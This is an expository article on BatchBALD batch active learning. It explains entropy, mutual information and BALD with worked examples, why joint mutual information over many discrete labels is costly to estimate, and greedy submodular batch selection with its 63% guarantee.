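# BatchBALD and the cost of computing mutual information over many discrete variables

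## Batch labelling and what mutual information measures

BatchBALD is a rule for choosing which unlabelled examples people should label next when a machine-learning model needs more training data and labels are expensive. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal introduced it in *BatchBALD* (2019) as an extension of BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), which scores examples one at a time. BatchBALD scores a whole batch by how much information its labels would jointly give about the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

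That score is a mutual information, a quantity from information theory that is much easier to write down than to compute. The exact calculation runs over every possible combination of labels, and ten images that can each belong to one of ten classes have ten billion combinations. Computing the same kind of score for text has the same problem, because a generated sentence is a string of tokens from a large vocabulary.

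### Why labels come in batches

BALD and BatchBALD are methods for active learning, in which the algorithm chooses its own training examples. The pool-based version starts with a small labelled training set and a large pool of unlabelled examples. A model trains on the labelled set. An acquisition function then scores the examples in the pool, and an oracle (usually a human expert) labels the highest-scoring ones. These join the training set, and the process repeats with a new model.

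This can save a lot of labelling. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) ran the loop on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, starting from 20 labelled images and adding ten per round. Their network reached a test error of 5% after acquiring 335 images with BALD, compared with 835 when they picked images at random.

Ideally the loop would request one label at a time, so that each choice could use everything learned from the previous labels. This is rarely practical with deep networks, because the model would have to be fully retrained after every label. Kirsch and colleagues give the example of commissioning a medical specialist to read a single MRI scan, then waiting for the model to retrain before commissioning another for the next scan. The lecture notes *Submodularity & Batch Acquisition* give a rate of over $200 an hour for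 medical experts. Batches also allow labelling in parallel. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning* (Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) mentions projects that require hundreds of annotators at once, and scientific experiments where one label can take months.

Practitioners label b points per round, which means choosing the later points in a batch without seeing the labels of the earlier ones. How much this hurts accuracy depends on the problem. In *Diversity-Aware Batch-Mode Active Learning for Efficient Sampling in Data-Driven Constitutive Modeling* (2026), which concerns models of how materials respond to load, batches of three or four gave much better accuracy than single acquisitions for the same number of retraining rounds, and were only slightly less accurate for the same number of labels. The experiments stopped at batches of four because, the paper argues, larger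 ones are hard to fill with points that are both uncertain and different from one another. *GATTA* (2026), on classifying the nodes of graphs, found that larger batches did consistently worse for the same number of labels, and attributes this to the model having fewer chances to update between labels. The benefit of the paper's own method, which improves the uncertainty estimates behind the scores, also shrank as batches grew. The paper suggests this may be because big batches fill up with similar uncertain nodes. A better selection rule can reduce that redundancy, but the model would still update less often than it would with smaller batches.

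### Entropy and mutual information

Whether two examples are redundant is a question about information, and the basic unit of account is entropy. An outcome of probability p carries a surprise of ln(1/p), and the entropy of a discrete random variable X is its average surprise:

H(X) = Σ p(x) ln(1/p(x)), summing over the values x.

A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325, and a coin with two heads has zero. These values use natural logarithms, so they are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Jeon and Van Roy (2024) motivate the definition through coding in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, since entropy is, to within one bit, the average length of the shortest code for the outcome.

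Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, when Y is known:

H(X | Y) = Σ p(x, y) ln(1/p(x | y)), summing over the pairs (x, y).

Learning a particular value of Y can leave someone more uncertain about X than before, but their average uncertainty over all values of Y cannot increase. Kirsch and Gal (2021) complain in *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML* that papers often leave this averaging unstated.

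The joint entropy H(X, Y) is the first formula applied to pairs of values. It obeys the chain rule H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X), so it equals H(X) + H(Y) when X and Y are independent and is smaller otherwise.

Mutual information is the expected drop in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. It is also symmetric, meaning that X carries as much information about Y as Y does about X, and BALD depends on this symmetry. Mutual information remains meaningful for continuous quantities such as network weights, whereas their entropy can be negative and depends on the units. Jeon and Van Roy point out that a variable spread evenly between 0 and ½ has a continuous entropy of −ln 2, and that doubling the variable, which only changes the units, raises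 its entropy by ln 2. These problems cancel in mutual information because it is a difference of two such entropies.

### Posterior samples

Mutual information between a label and the parameters is meaningful only if the parameters are uncertain, but ordinary training produces a single setting of them. A Bayesian treatment keeps a posterior, which is a probability distribution over settings given the data so far. No one can compute the posterior exactly for a neural network of reasonable size, so practitioners use k samples from it, each a plausible setting, and replace averages over the posterior with averages over the samples.

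The easiest source of samples is dropout, a training technique that switches off a random subset of the network's units on every pass to discourage overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that training this way approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a probability model over functions. Leaving dropout on at prediction time therefore draws samples from an approximate posterior, one for each random pattern of switched-off units, or mask. The network needs no change, and the k passes can run in parallel.

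The number of passes varies between studies. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 and found no significant difference with 50 or 500, while Kirsch and colleagues used between 10 and 100. An ensemble, meaning several separately trained networks, can replace these passes by using each member as a sample, but every member has to be trained.

When examples are scored together, each posterior sample must use the same dropout mask for the whole pool, because a sample is a single setting of the parameters. If the mask changed between candidates, their predictions would no longer come from the same sample. Kirsch and colleagues held the masks fixed for BatchBALD but let them vary for BALD, because the extra noise usually improved BALD's results.

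### BALD, with numbers

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, began from a natural aim: choose the example whose label should shrink the entropy of the parameters the most. Taken literally this is a nasty calculation. The parameters may number in the millions, and since nobody knows the label in advance, the posterior needs a separate update for every possible label of every candidate, which makes Nc updates for a pool of N examples and c classes. Symmetry gives a way out. The same mutual information, written from the label's side, is

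BALD(x) = I(y; ω | x, D) = H(y | x, D) − E[H(y | x, ω)],

where y is the label of x, ω stands for the parameters, D for the labelled data, and E for an average over the posterior. One posterior now serves the whole pool, and all the entropies are over a handful of classes. With k samples, where sample j assigns the class probabilities pⱼ, the estimate that Gal and colleagues use for deep networks is

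BALD(x) ≈ H(average of the pⱼ) − average of the H(pⱼ).

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The score is high only when the averaged prediction is uncertain but each sample's prediction is confident. This happens only when the samples confidently predict different labels, which is the disagreement that BALD is named after.

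The example used from here on has two classes and four equally weighted posterior samples. Its pool contains a point A, an exact copy of A called A', and a different point B.

| Point | P(label 1) under samples 1 to 4 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| A' | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| B | 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |

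For A, the four probabilities average to 0.5, and the entropy of an even split is ln 2 = 0.693. Each single sample has the same entropy as the nine-in-ten coin, 0.9 ln(1/0.9) + 0.1 ln(1/0.1) = 0.325. The difference is 0.368 nats. B also averages to 0.5, but its samples have a higher entropy of 0.500 each, so the difference is only 0.193 nats.

Computing the mutual information from the entropy of the parameters gives the same number. Before any label arrives, the four parameter samples are equally likely, so their entropy is ln 4 = 1.386. If A has label 1, Bayes' rule reweights the samples to 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, which lowers the entropy to 1.018. Label 0 swaps the high and low weights, so the entropy falls by 0.368 in either case.

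The first term alone, the predictive entropy, can serve as an acquisition function, but it can't distinguish A from B because both score 0.693. It would also give 0.693 to a point where every sample put the probability at 0.5, even though the label there is random and gives no information about which sample is right. BALD scores such a point at zero. Houlsby and colleagues' main objection to entropy sampling in classification is that it can keep querying regions where the labels are merely noisy. How much this matters in practice depends on how noisy the labels are. In the MNIST experiment of Gal and colleagues, predictive entropy needed 355 images to reach 5% error, compared with 335 for BALD. An even simpler score, one minus the averaged probability of the most likely class, needed 295. Handwritten digits are seldom truly ambiguous, which is probably why BALD's correction for noise helped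 so little.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The average entropy (0.325 for A) is usually read as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the labels and would remain if the parameters were known. BALD (0.368) is read as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right parameters and can be reduced with more data. The two add up to the total of 0.693. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard for active learning.

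In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues question both measures and the idea that they should add up at all. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists among the known defects that mutual information does not peak under complete ignorance. With two classes, for example, a posterior that spreads P(label 1) evenly from 0 to 1 is a fair picture of knowing nothing. Its BALD score is ln 2 − ½ ≈ 0.193, the same as B's to three decimals and about half of A's.

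In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) note that BALD can be badly wrong as an estimate of how much predictive uncertainty would eventually disappear with more data. They suggest it is better understood as an approximate measure of the short-run reduction in uncertainty about the parameters. That is enough for choosing the next few labels, but information about the parameters need not improve the predictions anyone cares about. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses mutual information because it is widely used and has a record in active learning, without defending it as the best measure.

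### From single scores to a joint score

The obvious way to fill a batch is to take the b examples with the highest BALD scores, which maximises the sum of the scores. In the example with b = 2, the sum is 0.368 + 0.368 = 0.736 for A with A' and 0.368 + 0.193 = 0.561 for A with B, so this top-b selection selects both copies.

The 0.736 cannot be a correct amount of information. Samples 1 and 2 make identical predictions for A, and so do samples 3 and 4. Labels for A and its copies can therefore only help distinguish the first pair from the second, which provides at most ln 2 = 0.693 nats, however many copies the oracle labels. B separates samples 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, so its label can provide information that labels for A cannot.

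Top-b selection can choose redundant points even without exact copies, which are rare in real pools. *Submodularity & Batch Acquisition* gives an example from MNIST, where top-b selection can choose many images of the digit 8 that all carry much the same information. The 2021 paper by Kirsch and colleagues explains that if the batch were added to the training set one example at a time, with retraining in between, the scores would change after each addition, but top-b selection assumes that their ranking would stay the same. On an MNIST network that started with 20 labelled images, the correlation between the first ranking and later ones fell as labels were added, and it fell most for the most informative points.

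BatchBALD drops the sum and asks for the mutual information between all the labels of the batch, taken jointly, and the parameters:

BatchBALD(x₁, …, x_b) = I(y₁, …, y_b; ω | x₁, …, x_b, D)
= H(y₁, …, y_b | x₁, …, x_b, D) − E[H(y₁, …, y_b | x₁, …, x_b, ω)].

The BatchBALD score has the same form as the BALD score but uses joint entropies instead of single ones, and the two are equal for a batch of one. For larger batches, the BatchBALD score is at most the sum of the individual BALD scores. The model treats labels as independent once the parameters are fixed, so the second term is the sum of the single-example terms. The correction for redundancy comes entirely from the first term, a joint entropy that is lower than the sum of the separate entropies whenever the labels are correlated.

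Kirsch and colleagues explain the difference with a picture of overlapping regions, one for the parameters and one for each label. The overlap between two regions represents the information they share. The BALD score of an example is the area where its label's region overlaps the parameter region. Adding up BALD scores counts an area twice if two labels both cover it. BatchBALD measures the union of these overlaps, so it counts every part once. It doesn't use the area common to all the labels because that would reward batches of near-identical examples.

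In this picture, the regions for A and its copy A' overlap substantially. They do not coincide completely because the model treats the copy's label as a fresh noisy draw, so a second label still adds some information about the parameters. B's region overlaps the parameters' region in a different place, so the joint score is higher for A and B than for A and A'.

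## Why joint mutual information is expensive to compute

Using the BatchBALD formula raises four separate difficulties. The pool contains too many possible batches to compare, and each batch has too many label configurations to list. The posterior samples are usually too few to represent all the information a large batch could provide. Random error in the scores can also be larger than the differences between candidates. These difficulties are more than a single problem of exponential computation. They have different remedies, and fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

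### The number of batches

Finding the exact best batch means scoring every set of b points in the pool. For b = 10 and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, there are about 1.7 × 10^41 such sets. A computer that scored a billion of them per second would need about 5 × 10^24 years.

Any score that depends on the batch as a whole has this problem, not just mutual information. Zhu and Hainy (2026), in *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models*, call true batch design infeasible for the same reason and choose their experiments one at a time. BatchBALD also builds its batch one point at a time, which reduces the number of scores to about 600,000. The other three difficulties arise in computing each score.

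### The number of label configurations

The score is a difference of two entropies, only one of which is hard to compute. The easy one is the entropy of the labels given the parameters. Labels are independent once the parameters are fixed, so the log probability of a configuration is a sum over examples, and the entropy splits into single-example terms. For ten points, ten classes and 100 posterior samples, this requires computing 1,000 entropies of ten terms each.

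The joint entropy without the parameters does not split, because the model has to average over the posterior before taking the logarithm:

p(y₁, …, y_b) ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ p(y₁ | ωⱼ) × … × p(y_b | ωⱼ), summing over the k samples.

This is an average of products, which generally differs from the product of the averages. In the earlier example, point A and its copy A' each have an average probability of 0.5 for label 1, so multiplying the averages would give 0.25 for both labels being 1. Averaging the products gives (0.81 + 0.81 + 0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.41. The labels are correlated because any sample that gives label 1 a high probability for A also does so for A'. Their joint entropy is 1.165 nats, which is less than the sum of their separate entropies, 1.386 nats, and can't be calculated from those entropies alone.

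An exact calculation therefore requires the probability of each of the c^b configurations. The number grows even faster with more classes. EMNIST, which adds handwritten letters to the digits, has 47 classes, so five points have 229 million configurations and ten have about 5 × 10^16. Each probability is an average over the k samples, and the whole calculation repeats for every candidate.

However, the joint entropy is the average surprise of a configuration, so it can be estimated from a random sample of configurations instead of the full list. Kirsch and colleagues switch to 10,000 sampled configurations after roughly the first four points of a batch, the same number of configurations that four points have with ten classes.

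### The ceiling set by the posterior samples

Sampling configurations does nothing about the posterior samples, which put a hard limit on the score. Inside the estimate, the parameters can take only k values, one for each sample. Let J be the number of the sample, with all values from 1 to k equally likely. The estimate is then the mutual information between the labels and J, and

I(y₁, …, y_b; J) = H(J) − H(J | y₁, …, y_b) ≤ H(J) = ln k.

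The inequality holds because J is discrete, so its entropy after observing the labels cannot be negative. The labels can at most identify which of the k samples is correct, no matter how much they would reveal about the true parameters.

The ceiling is 2.30 nats with k = 10, 4.61 nats with k = 100, and 5.99 nats (8.6 bits) with k = 400. A fully informative binary label provides one bit, so 400 samples cannot represent the information from nine such labels. With more classes, fewer labels are needed to reach the limit. A single fully informative label with ten classes provides ln 10 = 2.30 nats, the most that ten samples can represent. Kirsch and colleagues used ten samples for EMNIST, where they chose batches of five, and 100 for their main MNIST experiment.

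Near the ceiling, the estimate also stops distinguishing between candidates. Once the batch's labels would identify the right parameter sample, every remaining point in the pool has an estimated gain of zero, even though more labels might still greatly reduce the uncertainty in the real posterior.

Even well below the ceiling, the estimate is too low on average because entropy is concave, which means that a mixture of two distributions has an entropy at least as high as the average of their entropies. The mean of k sampled predictions is correct on average, but it fluctuates around the true prediction, and by Jensen's inequality these fluctuations lower its entropy on average. The other term in the score is an average of entropies, so it has no bias that would offset this error.

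In the small example, suppose the four parameter settings are the entire posterior, and someone estimates A's score from two independent draws. Half the time both draws make the same prediction for A and the estimate is zero, and the other half they disagree and the estimate is 0.368. The average estimate is 0.184, half the true score.

When the fluctuations are small, a second-order expansion gives the approximate shortfall:

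shortfall ≈ (1/2k) Σ Var[p(y | ω)] / p(y), summing over the configurations y.

For A alone, the average error with k samples is 0.32/k nats, or about 0.003 nats with 100 samples. The error is a bigger concern for a batch because the sum then runs over c^b configurations.

### The orthant example

*Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (Hu and Mussmann, 2025) describes a case where the number of posterior samples needed doubles with every point in the batch. The model is a two-class linear classifier whose weights have a Gaussian posterior centred on zero with the same spread in every direction. The batch consists of b points at right angles to one another. If, for instance, one point lies along each of the first b coordinate axes, the likely label of each point depends on the sign of one weight.

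The signs of b weights divide the space into 2^b regions called orthants, which are the four quadrants when b = 2. Each orthant corresponds to one label configuration, and by symmetry every configuration has probability 1/2^b. If the posterior is wide, most weights are large in magnitude and the classifier's predictions are confident. A posterior sample then gives a configuration almost no probability unless the sample lies in the matching orthant, which happens with probability 1/2^b.

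Ten points have 1,024 orthants, one for each configuration of labels. Hu and Mussmann use k = 400 in their experiments, and 400 draws would reach about 331 of the orthants on average. The other 693 would get estimated probabilities near zero, although each has a true probability of 1/1,024. When the predictions are confident, the true score of the batch is close to 10 ln 2 = 6.93 nats, but an estimate from 400 samples cannot exceed ln 400 = 5.99 nats. Twenty points have more than a million orthants.

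Hu and Mussmann consider this a more serious problem than the number of label configurations, which sampling can handle. Their method, ParBaLS, avoids computing large joint probabilities by retraining on sampled labels.

The example is deliberately extreme, because its labels are nearly noiseless and share no information. If the posterior were narrow, every sample would put each label at about 50:50, so the labels would be mostly noise and a few samples would be enough even for a large batch. The number of samples needed depends on how much information the batch provides, and a general result about sampling makes this more precise.

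Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution using draws from another. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) showed that, in a fairly general setting, the method needs about exp(D) draws, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the target distribution is from the one that supplies the draws. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates this number as a critical threshold. The threshold is sharp only on a logarithmic scale, so it gives the order of magnitude but is too coarse to determine whether 300 or 500 draws are enough.

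BatchBALD draws parameter samples from the current posterior. The parameter settings that contribute most to a configuration's probability are those that would be plausible after seeing its labels, so the target distribution is the updated posterior. The KL divergence of the updated posterior from the current one, averaged over all configurations, equals the mutual information between the labels and the parameters. A batch with r nats of mutual information therefore needs roughly e^r posterior samples, which agrees with the ln k ceiling on estimates from k samples.

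This gives a rough way to judge a value of k. Ten points, each as informative as A and with no overlap, would provide 3.68 nats and need at least 40 samples. Twenty such points would need about 1,600. The points in real batches overlap, so their joint information grows more slowly, but 100 samples could still be enough for a batch of ten and far too few for a batch of forty.

### Noise and shrinking gaps

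BatchBALD only has to rank the candidates, so an error that shifts all their scores equally is harmless. Random error can matter more as the batch grows, because the differences between candidates' scores tend to shrink and the error need not shrink with them. The differences shrink because each new label shares more information with the earlier ones, and the ceiling on joint mutual information limits the remaining gains.

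Suppose a batch has ten independent binary labels, each with a probability of 0.9 for its likelier class. The surprise of a configuration then has a standard deviation of about 2.1 nats, and the average over 10,000 sampled configurations has a standard error of about 0.02 nats. If the best two candidates differ by 0.005 nats, we can't reliably tell which is better from separate estimates with this much error. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many configurations. Kirsch and colleagues use the same sampled configurations for all candidates at a given step, which cancels part of the error when comparing them.

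The posterior samples also add noise, which more label configurations cannot reduce. Suppose the earlier two-draw estimate uses the same draws to score A and B. A quarter of the time, the draws agree about A but disagree about B, so A scores zero and B scores 0.193 nats. This ranking is wrong, even though the entropies are exact for the two samples used. The average estimated gap between A and B is also half the true gap, 0.088 nats instead of 0.175.

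Kirsch and colleagues found that BatchBALD did slightly worse on MNIST with batches of 40, and they suggest estimator noise as a possible reason. They also note that dropout's approximation to the posterior introduces significant noise. The limit on the joint score may also have contributed. With their 100 posterior samples, the score cannot exceed 4.61 nats, so the average gain is at most 0.115 nats for each of the 40 points.

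### When only samples are available

Other research on estimating mutual information has had even more discouraging results, but mostly for a harder version of the problem. *A Scalable Gradient-Free Method for Bayesian Experimental Design with Implicit Models* (Zhang, Bi and Zhang, 2021) distinguishes explicit models, which can compute the probability of an outcome given the parameters, from implicit models, which can only generate outcomes. Simulators are often implicit, so their users see only samples and have to infer everything else from them.

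McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on any method that computes a distribution-free lower bound on I(X; Y) from S sampled pairs of X and Y. Distribution-free means that the bound holds with at least 99% probability whatever distribution produced the samples. For S of 50 or more, such a bound is at most 2 ln S + 5 nats with at least 96% probability. With a million samples, the bound is therefore unlikely to exceed about 33 nats. A bound of 100 bits, which is 69 nats, would take about 9 × 10^13 samples.

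The proof relies on the birthday problem. If a distribution spreads its probability evenly over many more than S² outcomes, S draws will probably contain no repeats. The same is true of a distribution with vastly more outcomes, so the two sets of samples look alike. A lower bound on entropy that is valid for both distributions therefore cannot exceed the entropy of the smaller one, about 2 ln S. The same limit applies to mutual information because, for discrete variables, mutual information is never greater than the entropy of either variable. The result contradicts a published theorem that MINE, a neural-network estimator, needs only polynomially many samples. McAllester and Stratos found an error in that theorem's proof.

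Their limit applies to estimators with a guarantee, so an estimator without one may still be accurate. They propose one that subtracts one entropy estimate from another, taking each from a fitted model of the data. The limit also assumes that the guarantee must cover every possible distribution, so assumptions about the distribution can make a larger bound possible.

Estimating the entropy of a discrete variable from samples is hard for a related reason. The obvious approach is the plug-in estimate, which counts how often each outcome occurs and computes the entropy of those frequencies. It tends to be too low because the sample misses rare outcomes. Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, cite the leading term of this shortfall as (q − 1)/(2S) for q possible outcomes and S draws. They prove that the best possible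 estimator has a worst-case squared error of the order of

(q / (S ln q))² + (ln q)² / S.

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. When draws are scarce, the bias dominates. Reliable estimation needs at least on the order of q / ln q draws, while the plug-in estimate needs on the order of q. With ten points and ten classes, q is ten billion, so the minimum is about 430 million draws, up to a constant factor. This is about 23 times fewer than the plug-in estimate needs, but still impractical.

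Practical estimators of mutual information over many discrete variables are still scarce. Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi (2026), in *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion*, note that classical discrete estimators rapidly lose accuracy as the number of dimensions grows. They instead train a diffusion model, which learns to reverse a gradual corruption of the data, and use it to estimate the mutual information. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the model fits the data.

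These limits do not apply directly to BatchBALD, because a classifier is an explicit model. For any parameter setting, it gives the probability of every label, and multiplying these gives the probability of any configuration. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (2014) shows that an algorithm that can both draw outcomes and look up the probability of any outcome can estimate the entropy to within Δ using on the order of (ln(q/Δ))²/Δ² queries. For ten billion configurations and an error of 0.1 nats, this is about 64,000 queries, again up to a constant. Because ln q equals b ln c, the number of queries grows roughly with the square of the batch size instead of exponentially. *A Scalable Shannon Entropy Estimator* (2022) achieves a similar reduction for distributions defined by a logical formula, where the number of outcomes can double with every added bit but the number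 of queries grows at most in proportion to the number of bits.

The saving depends on knowing p(y), the probability averaged over the posterior. BatchBALD can compute p(y | ω) but has to estimate the average from k posterior samples. In the orthant example, knowing p(y | ω) barely helps, because each posterior sample gives nearly all its probability to one configuration. The k samples are then little more informative than k draws from an unknown distribution over 2^b outcomes, which is the large-alphabet problem again. BatchBALD's estimate of the joint entropy is therefore close to the plug-in estimate, with the same shortfall of about (2^b − 1)/(2k) when k is large.

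### What sampling can fix

Statisticians call this structure nested Monte Carlo, an outer average whose terms each contain a nonlinear function of an inner average. The usual version for designing experiments simulates m outcomes. For each outcome y, it draws k fresh parameter settings, averages p(y | ω) over them to estimate p(y), and takes the logarithm. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces the bias to the logarithm, because taking the log of an unbiased estimate of p(y) gives a biased estimate of log p(y).

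Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues show in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) that, for smooth functions, the mean squared error of a nested estimate with m outer samples and k inner samples for each falls as 1/m + 1/k². The total work T is proportional to mk, and the best split makes k proportional to the square root of m. The mean squared error then falls as T^(−2/3), compared with 1/T for an ordinary average. Cutting the root mean squared error by a factor of ten therefore takes about a thousand times the work, compared with a hundred times for an ordinary average.

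If k stays fixed, the nested estimate converges to the wrong answer however large m becomes, as Rainforth and colleagues showed on a problem with a known solution. *Risk-Aware Goal-Oriented Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) measured bias and variance separately over 1,000 repetitions. More outer samples steadily reduced the variance but left the bias nearly constant. More inner samples reduced the bias, but the overall error eventually stopped improving because the outer variance dominated. In BatchBALD, the label configurations are the outer samples and the posterior samples are the inner ones.

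However, *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design* (2019) notes that the usual nested estimator of information about all the parameters has a positive bias, whereas BatchBALD's is negative. The usual estimator generates each outcome from a separate parameter setting and leaves that setting out of the inner average. The average tends to miss the settings that explain the outcome best, so it underestimates the outcome's probability. BatchBALD generates its configurations from the same k samples that it averages over, so it overestimates their probabilities.

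Rainforth and colleagues also derive an estimator for discrete outcomes that has the same form as BatchBALD's exact calculation. It uses one set of k parameter samples for both terms and sums over every outcome, and its mean squared error falls at the ordinary rate of 1/k. But this rate holds for a fixed number of outcomes. Each point added to a BatchBALD batch multiplies that number by c, so the number of samples needed for a given accuracy can still grow exponentially with batch size.

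Sampling label configurations therefore removes the need to list all c^b of them, but adds some noise. It doesn't reduce the number of possible batches, raise the ln k ceiling, or correct the bias from having too few posterior samples. The last two require more posterior samples or better-placed ones. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (Brekelmans, Huang and Ghassemi, 2023) gets tight estimates of large mutual information when the full joint density is available. It uses annealed importance sampling, which moves the draws towards their target through a series of intermediate distributions. Doing this over the weights of a neural network, separately for many label configurations, would take far more computation than reusing one set of dropout masks. Without more or better-placed posterior samples, extra label configurations reduce the noise in the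 estimate but leave its bias. In the orthant example with ten points and 100 posterior samples, the estimate would settle at about 4.5 nats, while the true score is close to 6.9.

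## Choosing the batch one point at a time

BatchBALD avoids comparing every possible batch by building a single batch greedily, which means taking the best available point at each step and never reconsidering it. The algorithm that Kirsch and colleagues use starts with an empty batch and repeats two steps until the batch has b points:

1. For every point still in the pool, compute the BatchBALD score of the current batch with that point added.
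2. Add the point that gives the highest score.

The algorithm receives no labels and does not retrain the model during this process. In the running example, A and A' tie for first place at 0.368 nats. If the algorithm takes A, adding A' would bring the joint score to 0.514 nats and adding B would bring it to 0.561, so it picks B next.

### What each step maximises

The current batch has the same score whichever candidate comes next, so the candidate with the highest total is also the one with the largest gain. Let G be the set of points picked so far, y_G their labels and F(G) their BatchBALD score. By the chain rule for mutual information, adding a point x with label y gives

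F(G ∪ {x}) − F(G) = I(y; ω | y_G).

This is the BALD score of x given the labels of the earlier points. Those labels are still unknown, so the conditional mutual information is an average over every possible set of labels, weighted by the model's probability for each set. The value averaged for each set is the BALD score of x after updating the posterior on those labels.

If A has label 1, for instance, reweighting the four samples raises the predicted probability of label 1 for A' to 0.82, which has an entropy of 0.471 nats. Subtracting the noise term of 0.325 leaves 0.146. By symmetry, label 0 gives the same result. A' therefore adds 0.146 nats once A is in the batch, down from 0.368. B's predicted probability still averages 0.5 under the new weights, so B still adds 0.193 nats.

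### Diminishing returns

The BatchBALD score is submodular, so a point never adds more to a larger batch than to a smaller one inside it. The proof that Kirsch and colleagues give needs only two facts: a joint entropy is at most the sum of the separate entropies, and labels are independent once the parameters are fixed. For two points outside G with labels y₁ and y₂,

I(y₁; ω | y_G) + I(y₂; ω | y_G)
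= [H(y₁ | y_G) + H(y₂ | y_G)] − [H(y₁ | ω) + H(y₂ | ω)]
≥ H(y₁, y₂ | y_G) − H(y₁, y₂ | ω)
= I(y₁, y₂; ω | y_G).

Independence removes y_G from the second bracket and leaves it equal to the joint entropy H(y₁, y₂ | ω), so the inequality comes from the first bracket alone. The gain from adding two points together is therefore at most the sum of their separate gains. Subtracting the second point's gain from both sides shows that the first point adds no more once the second is in the batch than it did before. Repeating the argument one point at a time extends this result to any larger batch.

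Adding a point to the batch also never lowers the score, because conditional mutual information cannot be negative, and an empty batch scores zero. *Submodularity & Batch Acquisition* points out that people often confuse this monotonicity with diminishing returns, and that the guarantee for greedy selection needs both.

### The 63% guarantee

For any score with these properties, the greedy batch reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible batch's score. Nemhauser and colleagues proved this in 1978, according to OATML's *Human in the Loop* (2019), a blog post from the Oxford group that developed BatchBALD.

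The proof tracks the gap between the current score and the best batch's score, F*. Adding the entire best batch to the current one would bring the score to at least F*. By diminishing returns, the separate gains of those b points add up to at least the gap, so at least one of them must gain 1/b of it or more. The greedy choice gains at least as much as that point, so each step closes at least 1/b of the remaining gap. After b steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/b)^b × F*, which is less than F*/e. Greedy selection is therefore guaranteed at least 75% of F* for a batch of two and 65.1% for a batch of ten, and the guarantee approaches 63.2% as b grows.

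A greedy batch can fall short of the best one. Suppose the parameters are four fair coin flips and each label reveals two of them without error. Point P reveals flips 1 and 2, Q reveals flips 3 and 4, and R reveals flips 1 and 3. Each point alone scores 2 ln 2 = 1.386 nats, so greedy selection may start with R. Either of the other points then adds only one new flip, for a total of 2.079 nats. The best batch of two, P and Q, scores 2.773 nats, so the greedy batch gets 75% of the maximum.

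A wider search improves the guarantee slightly but takes far more computation. *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) studies algorithms that try every set of q starting points and complete each one greedily. By its formula, trying each point as the only starting point (q = 1) raises the guaranteed share for a batch of ten from 65.1% to 68.8%. On MNIST this would multiply the work by about 60,000. The paper also proves that no algorithm using the same order of computation can have a better guarantee for submodular functions in general.

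Greedy selection usually does much better than its worst case. *On Greedy Maximization of Entropy* observes that greedy solutions are almost optimal in practice, and explains this for one family of Gaussian models through curvature, a measure of how sharply gains diminish. If the points in a pool shared no information, their gains would not diminish and the greedy batch would be optimal.

### The earlier result for sensors

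Krause and Guestrin had proved the same guarantee for information gain in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012), work first presented in 2005. A graphical model is a joint distribution described by a graph that shows which variables depend directly on which others. Their main example was a building with a limited number of temperature sensors, where the aim was to choose those whose readings would most reduce uncertainty about the temperatures. The temperatures correspond to BatchBALD's parameters and the sensor readings to its labels.

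They require the readings to be independent given the temperatures and show what can happen without such a condition. Let X and Y be two fair coin flips, and let Z record whether they differ. Neither flip alone gives any information about Z, but the two together determine it. The second flip adds more than the first, so returns increase, and greedy selection has no basis for picking either flip. BatchBALD rules this out because its model treats labels as independent given the full set of parameters.

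Krause and Guestrin also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant factor better than 1 − 1/e unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. This holds even when the information gain of any given set is easy to compute. Their proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which asks for a fixed number of sets that together cover as many elements as possible. They turn each element into a coin flip and each set into an observation that reveals the flips of its elements, as in the example with P, Q and R, so the information gain in bits equals the number of elements covered. These problems also satisfy BatchBALD's independence condition, but they need labels with a very large number of classes. The result therefore applies to the general problem and gives little information about how hard it is to choose a batch from a ten-class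 image pool.

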